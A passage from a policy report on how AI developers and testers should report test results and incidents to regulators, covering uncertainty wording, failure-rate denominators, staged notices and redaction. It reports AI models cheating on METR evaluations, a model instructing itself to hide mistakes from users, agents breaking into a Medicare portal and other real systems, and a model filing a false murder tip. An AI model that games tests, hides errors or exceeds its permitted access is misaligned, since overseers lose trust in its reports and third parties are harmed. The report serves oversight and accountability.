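The scale's main weakness for AI is that it stops at 1%. A regulator would respond differently to a 1-in-200 chance of mass casualties than to a 1-in-200,000 chance, and the scale has no words for either. For probabilities below 1%, the sender should give the number and say where it came from.

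ICD 203 also tells analysts not to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. The probability is how likely the event is, and the confidence level is how well supported that estimate is. A reader of "We have moderate confidence that an attack is unlikely" can't tell whether the attack is improbable or the evidence is thin.

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study uncertainty in intelligence work, divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. In their survey experiments, each part separately affected how national security professionals evaluated a decision. Knowing how much the estimate could change helps a regulator judge whether to wait for more tests.

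A range alone can hide disagreement. The Shaping Tomorrow's World article *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* points out that "between .1 and .9" could mean that every expert is unsure, or that some say 10% and others 90%. If four reviewers put the probability near 10% and two near 60%, the report should give both estimates and how many reviewers gave each.

### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

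Research on the public suggests that a regulator is unlikely to stop listening because a report is full of ranges. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Stating uncertainty reduced trust only a little, and mostly when it was stated in words instead of numbers. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that a numerical range makes people less confident in the figure, as it should, but doesn't make them lose trust in the source.

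*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports much the same result for COVID-19 statistics, based on an international experiment with 10,519 people.

It is therefore safer to write "31 of 50 runs, so the true rate is probably between 48% and 74%" than "there is some uncertainty about this figure", which doesn't say how much. However, these experiments used facts such as official statistics, and the readers had no decision to make. A regulator that must defend a restriction in court may like a wide range less, but it would be worse off if the company's lawyers revealed the range first.

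### Three answers to the same test

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. For example, some of its submissions contained hidden code that would reveal the tests METR used for grading. The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating.

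| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a 40-hour task. It succeeds without cheating in two, cheats in four and fails in four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the testers discard those attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate is above half, so this task would suggest a time horizon longer than 40 hours only if cheating counts as success. Discarding attempts also left METR with no results for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

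Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that METR's figure of 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while its figure of 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Someone could use the first figure to exaggerate the model's abilities, by writing that it does seven weeks of expert work, or the second to play them down, by writing that it is no better than its predecessors.

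METR published all three and said that none was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Stating the basis was useful because a sceptical regulator can see that some of the evidence came from the developer and ask for those scores.

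A regulator also needs to know what each scoring rule measures. The score shows whether the model can do the work as intended if cheating counts as failure, and whether it can get the marks by any means if cheating counts as success. A model that gets the marks by stealing an answer key could not use that method on a task without one. The report should also record the cheating in a separate entry, because it is evidence about the model's behaviour regardless of how it is scored.

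METR thought OpenAI would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, because the model's cheating was fairly overt and OpenAI had reported other incidents. It added that a future model with far fewer visible problems might be more worrying, because that model might have learned to hide them. This reasoning shows readers why the bad behaviour was not a reason to panic and why a cleaner record would not prove a model safe.

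### A trial that found no difference

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology (2026)* describes the largest public randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work that could be misused. Of the 77 participants with AI help, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it. In a later model of the data, AI help made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

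A company could report that novices did slightly worse with AI, and a campaigner could report that AI made them 40% more successful. The two results hardly conflict, because the interval around each includes both no effect and a doubling of the success rate. Only nine people finished the sequence, and one more success in the AI group would have nearly closed the gap. A standard calculation on those nine puts the success rate with AI at about 0.8 times the rate without it, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 2.8.

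The comparison of completion rates tests the whole sequence, which is closer to what a regulator fears, but it rests on very few successes. The later statistical model uses more of the data but covers only single tasks. A fair summary would be: "AI models from mid-2025 did not measurably change how many novices finished the sequence. The results make a fivefold improvement improbable, but the trial could easily have missed a doubling, and it did not test newer models." "The trial found no evidence of uplift" is also defensible, but many readers would think the trial had found evidence against uplift.

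### Six runs out of how many?

Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which had gone wrong. BTW Media warns against using these figures to calculate a failure rate (0.004%, or about 1 in 23,500), because 141,006 is the number of runs Anthropic searched. The runs differed in model, task and set-up, and four of the six that went wrong affected the same organisation.

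A run can show whether a model will attack a real system only if the model can reach one. The useful denominator for the attack rate is therefore the number of runs in which the internet connection was open and the model had a reason to use it, perhaps because it could not find its intended target. Anthropic's July post does not give the number of such runs. If there were 600, the rate would be 1%, and if there were 60, it would be 10%.

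Anthropic later discovered that its first search had missed some runs with internet access, and it found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and found no other case as severe. The total was now seven bad runs, or about 1 in 69 million transcripts. The apparent failure rate had fallen by a factor of almost 3,000 even though Anthropic had found one more failure.

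Anthropic also built a simulation in which a hacking task had no permitted solution, so every run gave the model a reason to break the rules. Mythos 5, one of the models involved in the real incidents, took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These figures have a much better denominator, but they don't measure the chance of harm in ordinary use either, because an automated tester was used to provoke bad behaviour and the models that misbehaved described the situation as fake in their output.

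Reporting the number of runs matters even more when the score is zero. Suppose a model never escapes in 60 runs. If its true escape rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no escapes would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Testers can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, but they cannot say that it is zero. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, so 300 runs without an escape would put it near 1%.

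The shortcut works only if the runs are independent and each could have failed. If the model refused to start in 40 of the 60, only 20 are informative, and the upper limit is about 14%. Repeating scenarios can also mislead. Anthropic ran twelve scenarios five times each in one of its later tests. If all five runs of each scenario in such a test always had the same result, 60 clean runs would provide only as much information as twelve, and the limit would be about 22%. Readers can work this out from "No escapes in 60 runs across twelve scenarios, all with an open connection", but not from "The model did not escape".

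### One finding, written three ways

Return to the mock-network example, and suppose that run 37, in which the model probed another company's server, was one of the failures with safeguards off and better tools. A tester who wants action might write:

> Our new AI model took over a company network in most of our tests. In one, it broke out onto the open internet and targeted a real business. We cannot rule out a devastating attack, and the danger may be greater than our figures suggest.

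"Most of our tests" is true only of the set-up with better tools, since the model succeeded in 44 of 150 runs overall. "A company network" leaves out that the network was a mock-up that nobody was defending. "Cannot rule out" applies to nearly everything and gives no probability. The last clause explains why the figures might be too low but not why they might be too high.

A colleague worried about the launch might write:

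> The model that customers will use failed to complete the simulated exercise in 96% of runs. Higher scores occurred only under artificial laboratory conditions. A configuration issue, which we fixed the same day, gave one run limited outside connectivity. We have no evidence that the model could harm a real company.

The 96% figure is the 4% success rate subtracted from 100%, with no mention of the safeguards. The "artificial laboratory conditions" are the same conditions a thief would have with a stolen copy of the model. Readers can't tell from "outside connectivity" that the model probed somebody's server. The final sentence is true because nobody tested the model against a real company.

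A balanced version would be:

> With safeguards off and good tools, the model took a marked file from a mock network of twenty machines in 31 of 50 runs (62%, 95% interval 48–74%). With the safeguards customers will have, it did so in 2 of 50 (4%, interval 1–14%). These rates may be too high for a real company, because nobody was defending the network, and too low for a patient attacker, because we tested for two weeks. In one of the failed runs, the model used a configuration error to reach the open internet and probed another company's server, but did not get in. We have fixed the error and told the company. We think it likely (55–80%) that a person without hacking experience could use the model, without safeguards, to take over a similar undefended network within a week. Our confidence is moderate because we tested only one network and two of six reviewers thought the probability was below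 50%. We recommend that nobody release the model for download until we have tested it against a defended network.

This version puts both success rates in the first two sentences, so a reader who stops there still knows what the model can do and how much the safeguards matter. It explains why one limitation means the results may overstate the danger and why the other means they may understate it. Anxious readers learn that the model did not get into the server and that there is a next step short of a ban, while sceptical readers get counts to check and a disagreement to ask about.

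The account of run 37 describes what the model did and makes no claim about what it wanted or believed. Anthropic's experience supports this approach. The company first wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had said it believed. It would not have needed to correct a statement such as "The model wrote that the target was simulated."

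Before sending the report, the developer can ask a few colleagues who have not seen the results to read the draft and each write down how probable they think the attack is. If they answer 20% and the testers meant 65%, the testers should rewrite the draft.

### When a sender may soften

A tester who softens a figure to offset an official's overreaction has to know how large the overreaction is. Halving the figure works only if the official doubles every risk he reads about. The report also has other readers, and a sceptical minister may halve the figure again. An official who discovers the practice will start correcting for it, as the regulator does in Kőszegi's model, and will then misread testers who report their figures unchanged.

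A sender should never change the content of a finding for the reader's sake. The content includes the numbers, the conditions they were measured under, what the model did, how severe the harm could be, and how sure the testers are. Replacing "62%" with "some success" changes the content even though both are true, because the reader can't recover the number from the phrase.

Testers can help the reader by changing a report's order or context without removing information. They can phone before the report arrives, begin by saying that nobody was hurt, or explain that 62% is not the chance of an attack next year. They can also leave out vivid descriptions of how victims would die, as long as the report states how many people might die and how probable that is. Omitting such descriptions is probably the most defensible way to soften a report, because frightening detail can make people neglect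 the probability and adds nothing to the estimate.

Order and context can still mislead. A regulator may miss a 62% score on page nine, after eight pages about safeguards, and "lower than our main rival's model" sounds reassuring even if both models are dangerous. The sender can prevent most of this by putting the worst result that bears on the decision in the first paragraph and choosing its comparisons before it sees the score. To check whether the softer of the two drafts has changed the content, the sender can ask someone to list the facts in each and compare the lists.

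An outside review can also soften a report. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR disclosed this and said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. It also said that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A regulator cannot confirm from such a disclosure that nobody softened the text, but it learns who had the chance and can ask to see the earlier draft.

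## When to report, and what to say before the investigation is finished

A developer that waits until it has all the facts may report too late for anyone to act on them. OpenAI knew by August 12, 2026, that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website, but it did not tell the government until September 10 because it wanted to complete its investigation first.

A late report can involve three separate delays: from the event to its detection, from detection to notice (when the developer tells an authority or the affected organisation), and from notice to publication. These delays have different causes, and a deadline that shortens one may not shorten the others.

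### Where the weeks went

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had set an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one agency. Early on June 19 in Australia (June 18 in the US), it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI recorded the break-in nearly two months later, while reviewing billions of past runs after the Hugging Face breach. The Australian government made the break-in public on September 24.

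In a smaller case in Philadelphia, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip through the page's form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. A spam filter caught the message. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's account in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic found it on September 28 and told the police on October 7, and Anthropic and the police both published statements on October 9.

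| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | up to 55 days | at least 29 days | 14 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days |

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A rule requiring notice within a day of detection would have led Anthropic to report it about a week sooner, while a weekly review of what its agents had sent to outside websites might have led it to report two months sooner.

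Legal deadlines mostly don't account for how long a company takes to notice an incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that deadlines in the EU's code of practice start when a company becomes aware of an incident. A company that seldom reads its logs can therefore report an incident later than one that reads them every day.

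Slow detection also lets the same incident happen again. The Anthropic model that filed incomplete visa applications with the State Department did so in May and again in August. If someone had spotted the May applications, they could have blocked the site before August.

Anthropic said that the Philadelphia tip and similar cases had little real-world impact, but that the same behaviour could do far more damage as models become more powerful. According to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, the company informed the White House and every agency involved, built tools that block such actions automatically, and plans to report new cases as it finds them.

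### The email to Services Australia

OpenAI's four weeks of silence after detection are harder to excuse, because the company already knew its agent had got in. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but it sent them a five-paragraph email.

The email went to an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, takes cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the message about 36 hours after it arrived. They did not confirm the flaw until September 15. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator were told nine days after the email. The email had offered a briefing, but the agency did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22. The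 government was therefore responsible for some of the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for being slow, but he also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The choice of template may have made things worse. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws in other organisations' software, favours private messages to a security address after an internal review and commits to no strict publication date. That suits a researcher who has found a flaw but not exploited it. OpenAI's agent had already broken into the server, but the email called this a "security vulnerability", and the agency's security chief told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". The agency would probably have passed the email on faster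 if it had been headed "Our agent broke into your server on June 19".

OpenAI apologised on September 28. "We also should have handled our response better," it wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he also promised to notify those affected immediately, provide regular updates and review agents' test runs back to November 2025.

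### A fault shared by four developers

Irregular, a private company that tests models for developers, ran cybersecurity tests in May 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real systems. Irregular has since said that all the break-ins were part of one issue and that it told the developers in late July (Constantin, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, 2026). The four companies then disclosed the break-ins separately. Anthropic did so at the end of July, and Google confirmed its part on September 18.

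OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, which left the test systems connected to the internet even though the models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic had likewise blamed an operational failure.

A reader following these announcements could easily have counted four independent failures. Constantin notes that four laboratories losing control of four models would be evidence about the models' capabilities, whereas a badly configured test environment is a supplier-management problem. A regulator choosing between restricting models and inspecting test companies needed to know which it was. Misconfiguration would not explain everything, however, since an open connection does not make a model attack the third parties it can reach.

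A tester that discovers a fault that affects several developers should tell all its clients on the same day. It should send the regulator one notice that gives the cause and the number of developers involved. Each developer should then describe what its own model did. Testing contracts may forbid these disclosures, so developers should permit them when they sign. A developer that hears about a problem from its supplier should count its reporting deadline from that day, even if its review has barely begun.

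### What a week of waiting costs

Waiting can be sensible when the developer doesn't yet know whether anything happened. Suppose it finds signs that an AI agent broke into a public agency's server, and it needs four weeks to be sure. Reporting a false alarm now would cost $200,000, mainly because the agency would take a service offline to search it. If the break-in was real, each week of delay would cost $100,000, because criminals could use the same flaw.

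Let p be the chance that the break-in was real and n the number of weeks the investigation will take. Reporting now is cheaper on average when:

p × n × $100,000 > (1 − p) × $200,000

At p = 50% and n = 4, waiting costs an expected $200,000 and reporting now costs $100,000. The developer should report immediately if p is above one-third.

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the sender asks the agency to do. A request such as "please save your logs from June 19 and check them for this address" might cost the agency only $20,000 if the alarm proves wrong. The table shows how likely the break-in must be for reporting at once to be the better choice.

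| Length of investigation | If a false alarm costs $200,000 | If it costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 67% | 17% |
| 2 weeks | 50% | 9% |
| 4 weeks | 33% | 5% |
| 8 weeks | 20% | 2% |

A cheap first notice is therefore worth sending even when the developer thinks the alarm is probably false. When the notice is expensive, a quick check beforehand can still be worth the delay. At p = 50%, a day's delay costs about $7,000 on average. If a day of checking would expose half of the false alarms without missing a real break-in, it would save $50,000 with the expensive notice but only $5,000 with the cheap one.

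The developer has an incentive to wait because other people bear most of the harm from delay. Suppose it bears half the harm from a false alarm and a tenth of the harm from each week's silence. Reporting before a four-week investigation is then in its interest only if the probability that the danger is real is at least 71%, instead of 33% if it bore all the harm. This is a reason to set the deadline in advance and not to let whoever would have to explain a false alarm control it.

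The harm from delaying a report rarely grows at a steady rate. If the agency deletes its server logs after 60 days, a notice on day 59 may save evidence that would be gone by day 61. Neither the developer nor the regulator is likely to know well how much harm each week of delay does, but the developer can ask which deadline at the agency it might be about to miss.

For a dangerous test score, that deadline is usually the release date. In the mock-network test, suppose the model reached the file in 7 of its first 10 runs with safeguards off. Another 40 runs remain, and the launch is three weeks away. The 95% interval is 35–93%, which is too wide for a final judgement but narrow enough to justify telling the regulator that a high score is likely. The notice should state how many runs remain, because early batches can mislead. A model with a true success rate of 40% would succeed at least seven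 times in about one in 18 first batches.

### OpenAI's own deadlines

On September 16, 2026, six days after the email to Australia, OpenAI published a voluntary policy called *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish it and how much investigation it needs. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) confirms disclosure targets of six business days for cases that are ready and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Employees who disagree with a refusal to publish can take the matter to senior leaders.

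Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, go on a slower track. OpenAI set no fixed timetable for them, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, so the policy is strictest about the cases that involve outsiders least. OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face breach would have counted as a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare break-in presumably would have too.

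There are good reasons to delay publishing an unpatched flaw in somebody else's server, but they don't justify delaying private notice after detection. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends. A firmer policy would require private notice to anyone affected within a day and let only the public account wait. Kwon's later promise of immediate notice comes close to this. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

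Even so, the targets are a large improvement on what OpenAI did before. The company called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc" and admitted that it had often waited to collect several cases in one report, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates of May 25 for at least three of the six cases published with the policy, 114 days before publication. OpenAI discovered the most recent case on August 9. If counted from that day, the new targets would have required publication by August 17 or August 25 instead of September 16.

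In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself instructions during training to hide mistakes from users. OpenAI discovered this on July 9, the day it released the model, and customers used Sol for almost ten weeks before the company published the case.

The time limit should run from the date an employee first flags a case. If it runs from the date a team assigns the case to a track, the case can sit in a queue for a month and still meet a six-day target. OpenAI could publish the date of the first flag with each report.

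The policy also leaves OpenAI to decide what to publish, and its earlier judgement was poor in at least one case. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials knew but did not disclose it, and later said that it was not a security incident and that it resembled behaviour they had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The resemblance is a weak reason for not disclosing it, because a repeat shows that the first fix failed or was too narrow. Under the new policy, an incident can qualify for disclosure without causing harm or revealing a wider pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. This at least prevents OpenAI from using a lack of damage as an excuse.

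### Reporting in stages

A developer can mostly avoid choosing between an early report and a complete one by reporting in stages. The EU's code already uses this approach for serious incidents. The version below also covers near-misses and test results. Its deadlines are suggestions, and a shorter legal deadline overrides them.

| Message | When | What to include | What to list as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
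| First notice | Within a day of a credible suspicion | What seems to have happened, when and to whom; what the recipient should do now; a person to call; the date of the next message | Whether it really happened, how far it went, whether it is still going on |
| Provisional assessment | Within a week | The likeliest explanation and its probability, the main alternative, the evidence so far | The cause, if unsettled, and which logs or test runs nobody has searched |
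| Full report | When the investigation ends, with an update at least every four weeks until then | The sequence of events, the cause, the harm, the model's part in it, the repairs | What the investigation could not establish, and why |
| Correction | Within a day of finding an error | The old statement beside the new one, and the evidence for the change | Whether other statements depend on the same error |

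On August 12, OpenAI could have sent Services Australia something like this:

> One of our AI agents broke into your Medicare statistics portal at about 4 a.m. on June 19, your time. It made the server run commands without a password. We found this while reviewing old test runs. We do not yet know whether it read patient records, left anything on the server or reached other systems. Please save all logs from June 19 onwards and block outside commands to the reporting page. Our head of security will answer this number at any hour. We will write again by August 19, even if we have learnt nothing new.

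The message does not need to explain why the agent did it. It would have let the agency close the hole four weeks sooner, and staff could have used its list of unknowns to decide where to look first. OpenAI should also have kept phoning until a named official confirmed that someone had read the message, because an unread email gives the sender a record but does not warn anyone.

The promised date for the next message is important because without it the recipient cannot tell whether silence means that the investigation found nothing, that it is still running or that the company has lost interest. The date also gives both sides a set time to discuss publication. An agreed date would have spared Australian officials the worry that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready.

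Developers are most tempted to explain too much in the provisional assessment. In the first days, a developer usually has the agent's commands and written reasoning but not the other organisation's logs, so it knows more about what the agent tried to do than about what the agent achieved. The assessment should state the two separately. A statement such as "The agent requested the patient table, and we cannot see whether the server replied" is useful to an official with access to the server.

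The EU's code gives a reasonable minimum for the full report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the timeline, the harm, those affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and the root cause. A developer should also include the three delays, with dates, because otherwise nobody can tell whether its monitoring or its lawyers need to be quicker.

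### Withdrawing an alarm

If developers follow the cost table, they will send many first notices that turn out to be wrong. Ten notices about events that each have a 30% chance of being real should lead to about seven withdrawals, and a developer that has never withdrawn a notice is probably waiting too long to send them. In each first notice, developers should state a rough probability that the event is real and what evidence would lead them to withdraw the notice, so that the regulator expects withdrawals and does not treat them as blunders.

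Saying in advance what would lead to a withdrawal also helps with the dilemma that Kamijo and colleagues describe, in which people take a change of advice as a sign that the expert knows little. A tester who wrote on Monday "we will withdraw this if the server logs show no outside connection" and withdraws it on Thursday for that reason is applying a test that the regulator has already seen, rather than changing her mind.

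A developer that withdraws an alarm should tell everyone who received it, as prominently as it raised the alarm. It should explain what it had thought, which evidence changed that, and whether any precaution can now end. If an agency took a portal offline because of the alarm, the developer should acknowledge that and not describe the episode as a successful exercise.

A regulator has reason to be more suspicious when a developer withdraws a warning than when it issues one, because the developer usually gains from the withdrawal. The developer should therefore attach the logs or test runs that settled the matter and invite the agency to check them before relaxing any precaution. Where possible, someone outside the product team should sign the withdrawal.

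Many early reports will never be proved or disproved, and a developer should not withdraw those. OpenAI told Services Australia that its review "found no evidence" that the model had accessed patient records. That is reassuring only if the review could have found such evidence. If complete server logs show every file the agent opened, the developer can withdraw the concern about patient records. If the logs for that night no longer exist, it should say that the question is still open and that it can no longer answer it.

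## Who should see which details, and how government testers pass findings on

The full record of the mock-network test would help both regulators and criminals. It contains the prompts and tools that raised the model's success rate from 22% to 62%, and the address of the server the model probed in run 37. It may also describe training methods that the developer's rivals would like to have. If a security agency has added a list of real companies with similar networks, that list may be classified, in which case most of the developer's staff could not legally read it.

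A single report for everybody would have to leave all of this out, so the regulator would know no more than the public. The alternative is to write several versions, but whoever prepares them decides what to leave out of each one.

### Which reader gets what

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach differential disclosure. It sorts a developer's information into three groups. Only governments receive the first, which covers development and deployment details such as training data, hardware and planned uses. Governments, other developers and independent experts all receive the other two, which cover risks and harms (including test results and near-misses) and safeguards.

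A rival would therefore learn what the model did in run 37 but not how the developer built the model, and only if the rival shared its own findings. Kolt and colleagues call this sharing requirement reciprocity. The developer could remove its name from what rivals and experts see, though they might guess it from the tests. Governments would see the name, but the developer could send its most dangerous findings to only some agencies.

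Kolt and colleagues admit that the groups overlap. A new training method that makes a model refuse dangerous requests is both a safeguard other developers could copy and a commercial advantage. A developer could cite commercial advantage to call many things trade secrets, including results that are merely embarrassing.

The scheme also protects trade secrets better than it protects the public from attackers. Under its appendix on biology, rival companies and outside experts, but not the public, would receive test results on whether a model can explain how to acquire or make a dangerous pathogen, so safety depends on how securely all the recipients store them. Three of the paper's ten contributors worked on it while at Google DeepMind, which may explain the attention to rivals.

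The table below applies the idea to the mock-network test, adds a public version, and sorts details by danger as well as commercial value. It is a suggestion, not an existing rule.

| Version for | What it contains | What it leaves out | Who approves the omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | All twelve fields of the report, the full account of run 37, and any trade secrets needed to check the judgement | Working attack instructions, unless the regulator can store them safely | The security agency, for attack instructions only |
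| Security agency | The regulator's version, plus the prompts, tools and complete logs | Trade secrets that have no bearing on the danger | The regulator |
| Other developers | What the model did, how the controls failed, and the repairs | Training methods, working prompts, and the name of the company whose server the model probed | The security agency for attack details, and the regulator for trade secrets |
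| The public | Both success rates, the number of runs, the test conditions, the outcome of run 37, the judgement, any dissent, and what nobody tested | Attack details, trade secrets, personal data and classified material | The regulator, after the developer and the security agency propose cuts |

The regulator seldom needs the prompts that got past the model's refusals. An official can decide on a restriction after learning that testers did this in an afternoon with well-known methods, even if the official could not repeat what they did.

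Nobody who gains from leaving a detail out should make the final decision on whether to omit it. This includes security agencies, since an agency that breaks into foreign networks may prefer to keep a newly discovered software flaw secret. Some details still have to be kept from the public. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, gives as examples step-by-step attack methods and the exact weaknesses of a defence still in use. It suggests that public summaries instead cover an event's scope and consequences, the limits of the investigation, and the steps taken to prevent a repeat.

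Regulators in the EU and California already receive confidential reports alongside the public ones. The developer writes both, so a regulator has to compare them to find out what the public reports leave out.

### Showing that something is missing

A public account of run 37 might read, "In one run, the model contacted an outside server." Many readers would take this as the whole story. A better version marks the gap where it occurs:

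> In one of the 50 runs, the model used a configuration error to reach the open internet and probed another company's server. It did not get in. [Removed: a description of the error and the server's address, half a page. Reason: the company is still repairing the server. The regulator has the full text. We will review this removal by March 1.]

The note gives the reason for the redaction, who holds the full text, how much is missing, and when the reason might lapse. The reported totals also have to include redacted runs. If the developer removes run 37, one of 50 runs, for security reasons and reports a total of 49, nobody can tell that one is missing.

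California's SB 53 already requires part of this. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Sometimes a note describing what was removed from a public report would help an attacker. A terrorist who reads "Removed: the name of the pathogen that the model can help someone make" learns that the model is worth trying. A vaguer label helps only if harmless reports carry it too. Every public report on biological tests could therefore refer to a confidential annex, even if the annex is a single line stating that there is nothing to add. The regulator would know which annexes contained further details.

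The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full report. An official who receives the report two years later can compute the code again, and if it doesn't match, somebody has changed the text.

### From finder to defender

Some findings are most useful to people who do not control the model. Suppose a researcher discovers that a commercially available model can find flaws in the software that controls water pumps. The model's developer can try to block requests to find such flaws, but it cannot fix the software, and another company's model may have the same ability next month.

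IAPS's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would get this finding to the people who can. ("Dual-use" means that the ability can serve both attack and defence.) It would work in three steps:

1. A finder, in this case the researcher, sends the evidence to a central clearinghouse. Finders could also be developers or government testers, and some would have a legal duty to report.
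2. The clearinghouse, which IAPS calls the coordinator, decides whether the report is noteworthy and who needs it.
3. Defenders receive the report, analyse it further and respond. For the pumps, these might be the agency responsible for water security and the company that makes the software.

IAPS wants Congress to choose the coordinator, and either Congress or the president to name the agencies that lead each group of defenders. It also asks developers to give independent researchers a way to report dangerous abilities. Finally, it asks developers to work with defenders to find abilities the defenders could use. For example, the water companies could use the same model to search their own software for flaws.

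A coordinator's files would describe the most dangerous abilities of every leading model, so foreign spies would try to steal them. A slow or timid coordinator could also delay findings that now reach people through several informal routes. Setting a deadline for forwarding each report and letting finders contact defenders directly in an emergency would each reduce these delays.

The United States has since adopted only parts of this. When Kolt and colleagues wrote their paper, an executive order by President Biden required developers to give the federal government the results of certain safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. CAISSI and the National Security Agency, which receive voluntary reports under the October 2026 key practices, could together act as a coordinator. But those reports concern agents that exceeded their instructions, so the researcher's finding would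 not qualify, because the model did what he asked.

### What government testers can pass on

Government testers could be the most useful source of dangerous findings, because they have access to models that outsiders don't. Britain's AISI gets this access through voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. It shares its findings with developers so they can strengthen safeguards before release, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* explains.

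This private route can work well. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI's staff got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Companies try to fix the problems AISI finds and then report back. AISI also works with Britain's national security agencies, so some findings reach defenders too.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that by January 2026, AISI had tested 22 anonymised models and found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, but had published detailed performance tests of only two named models. Leaving out the names lets a tester describe an industry-wide problem without embarrassing any one company, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between two products. AISI has since published results for several named models, including findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic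 announced it.

The US centre also relies on voluntary agreements, and a June 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to arrange such agreements for testing advanced models before wide release. The Space Lab's *Trump's White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026), a commentary from that summer, noted that the administration had not publicly explained how it would report the results.

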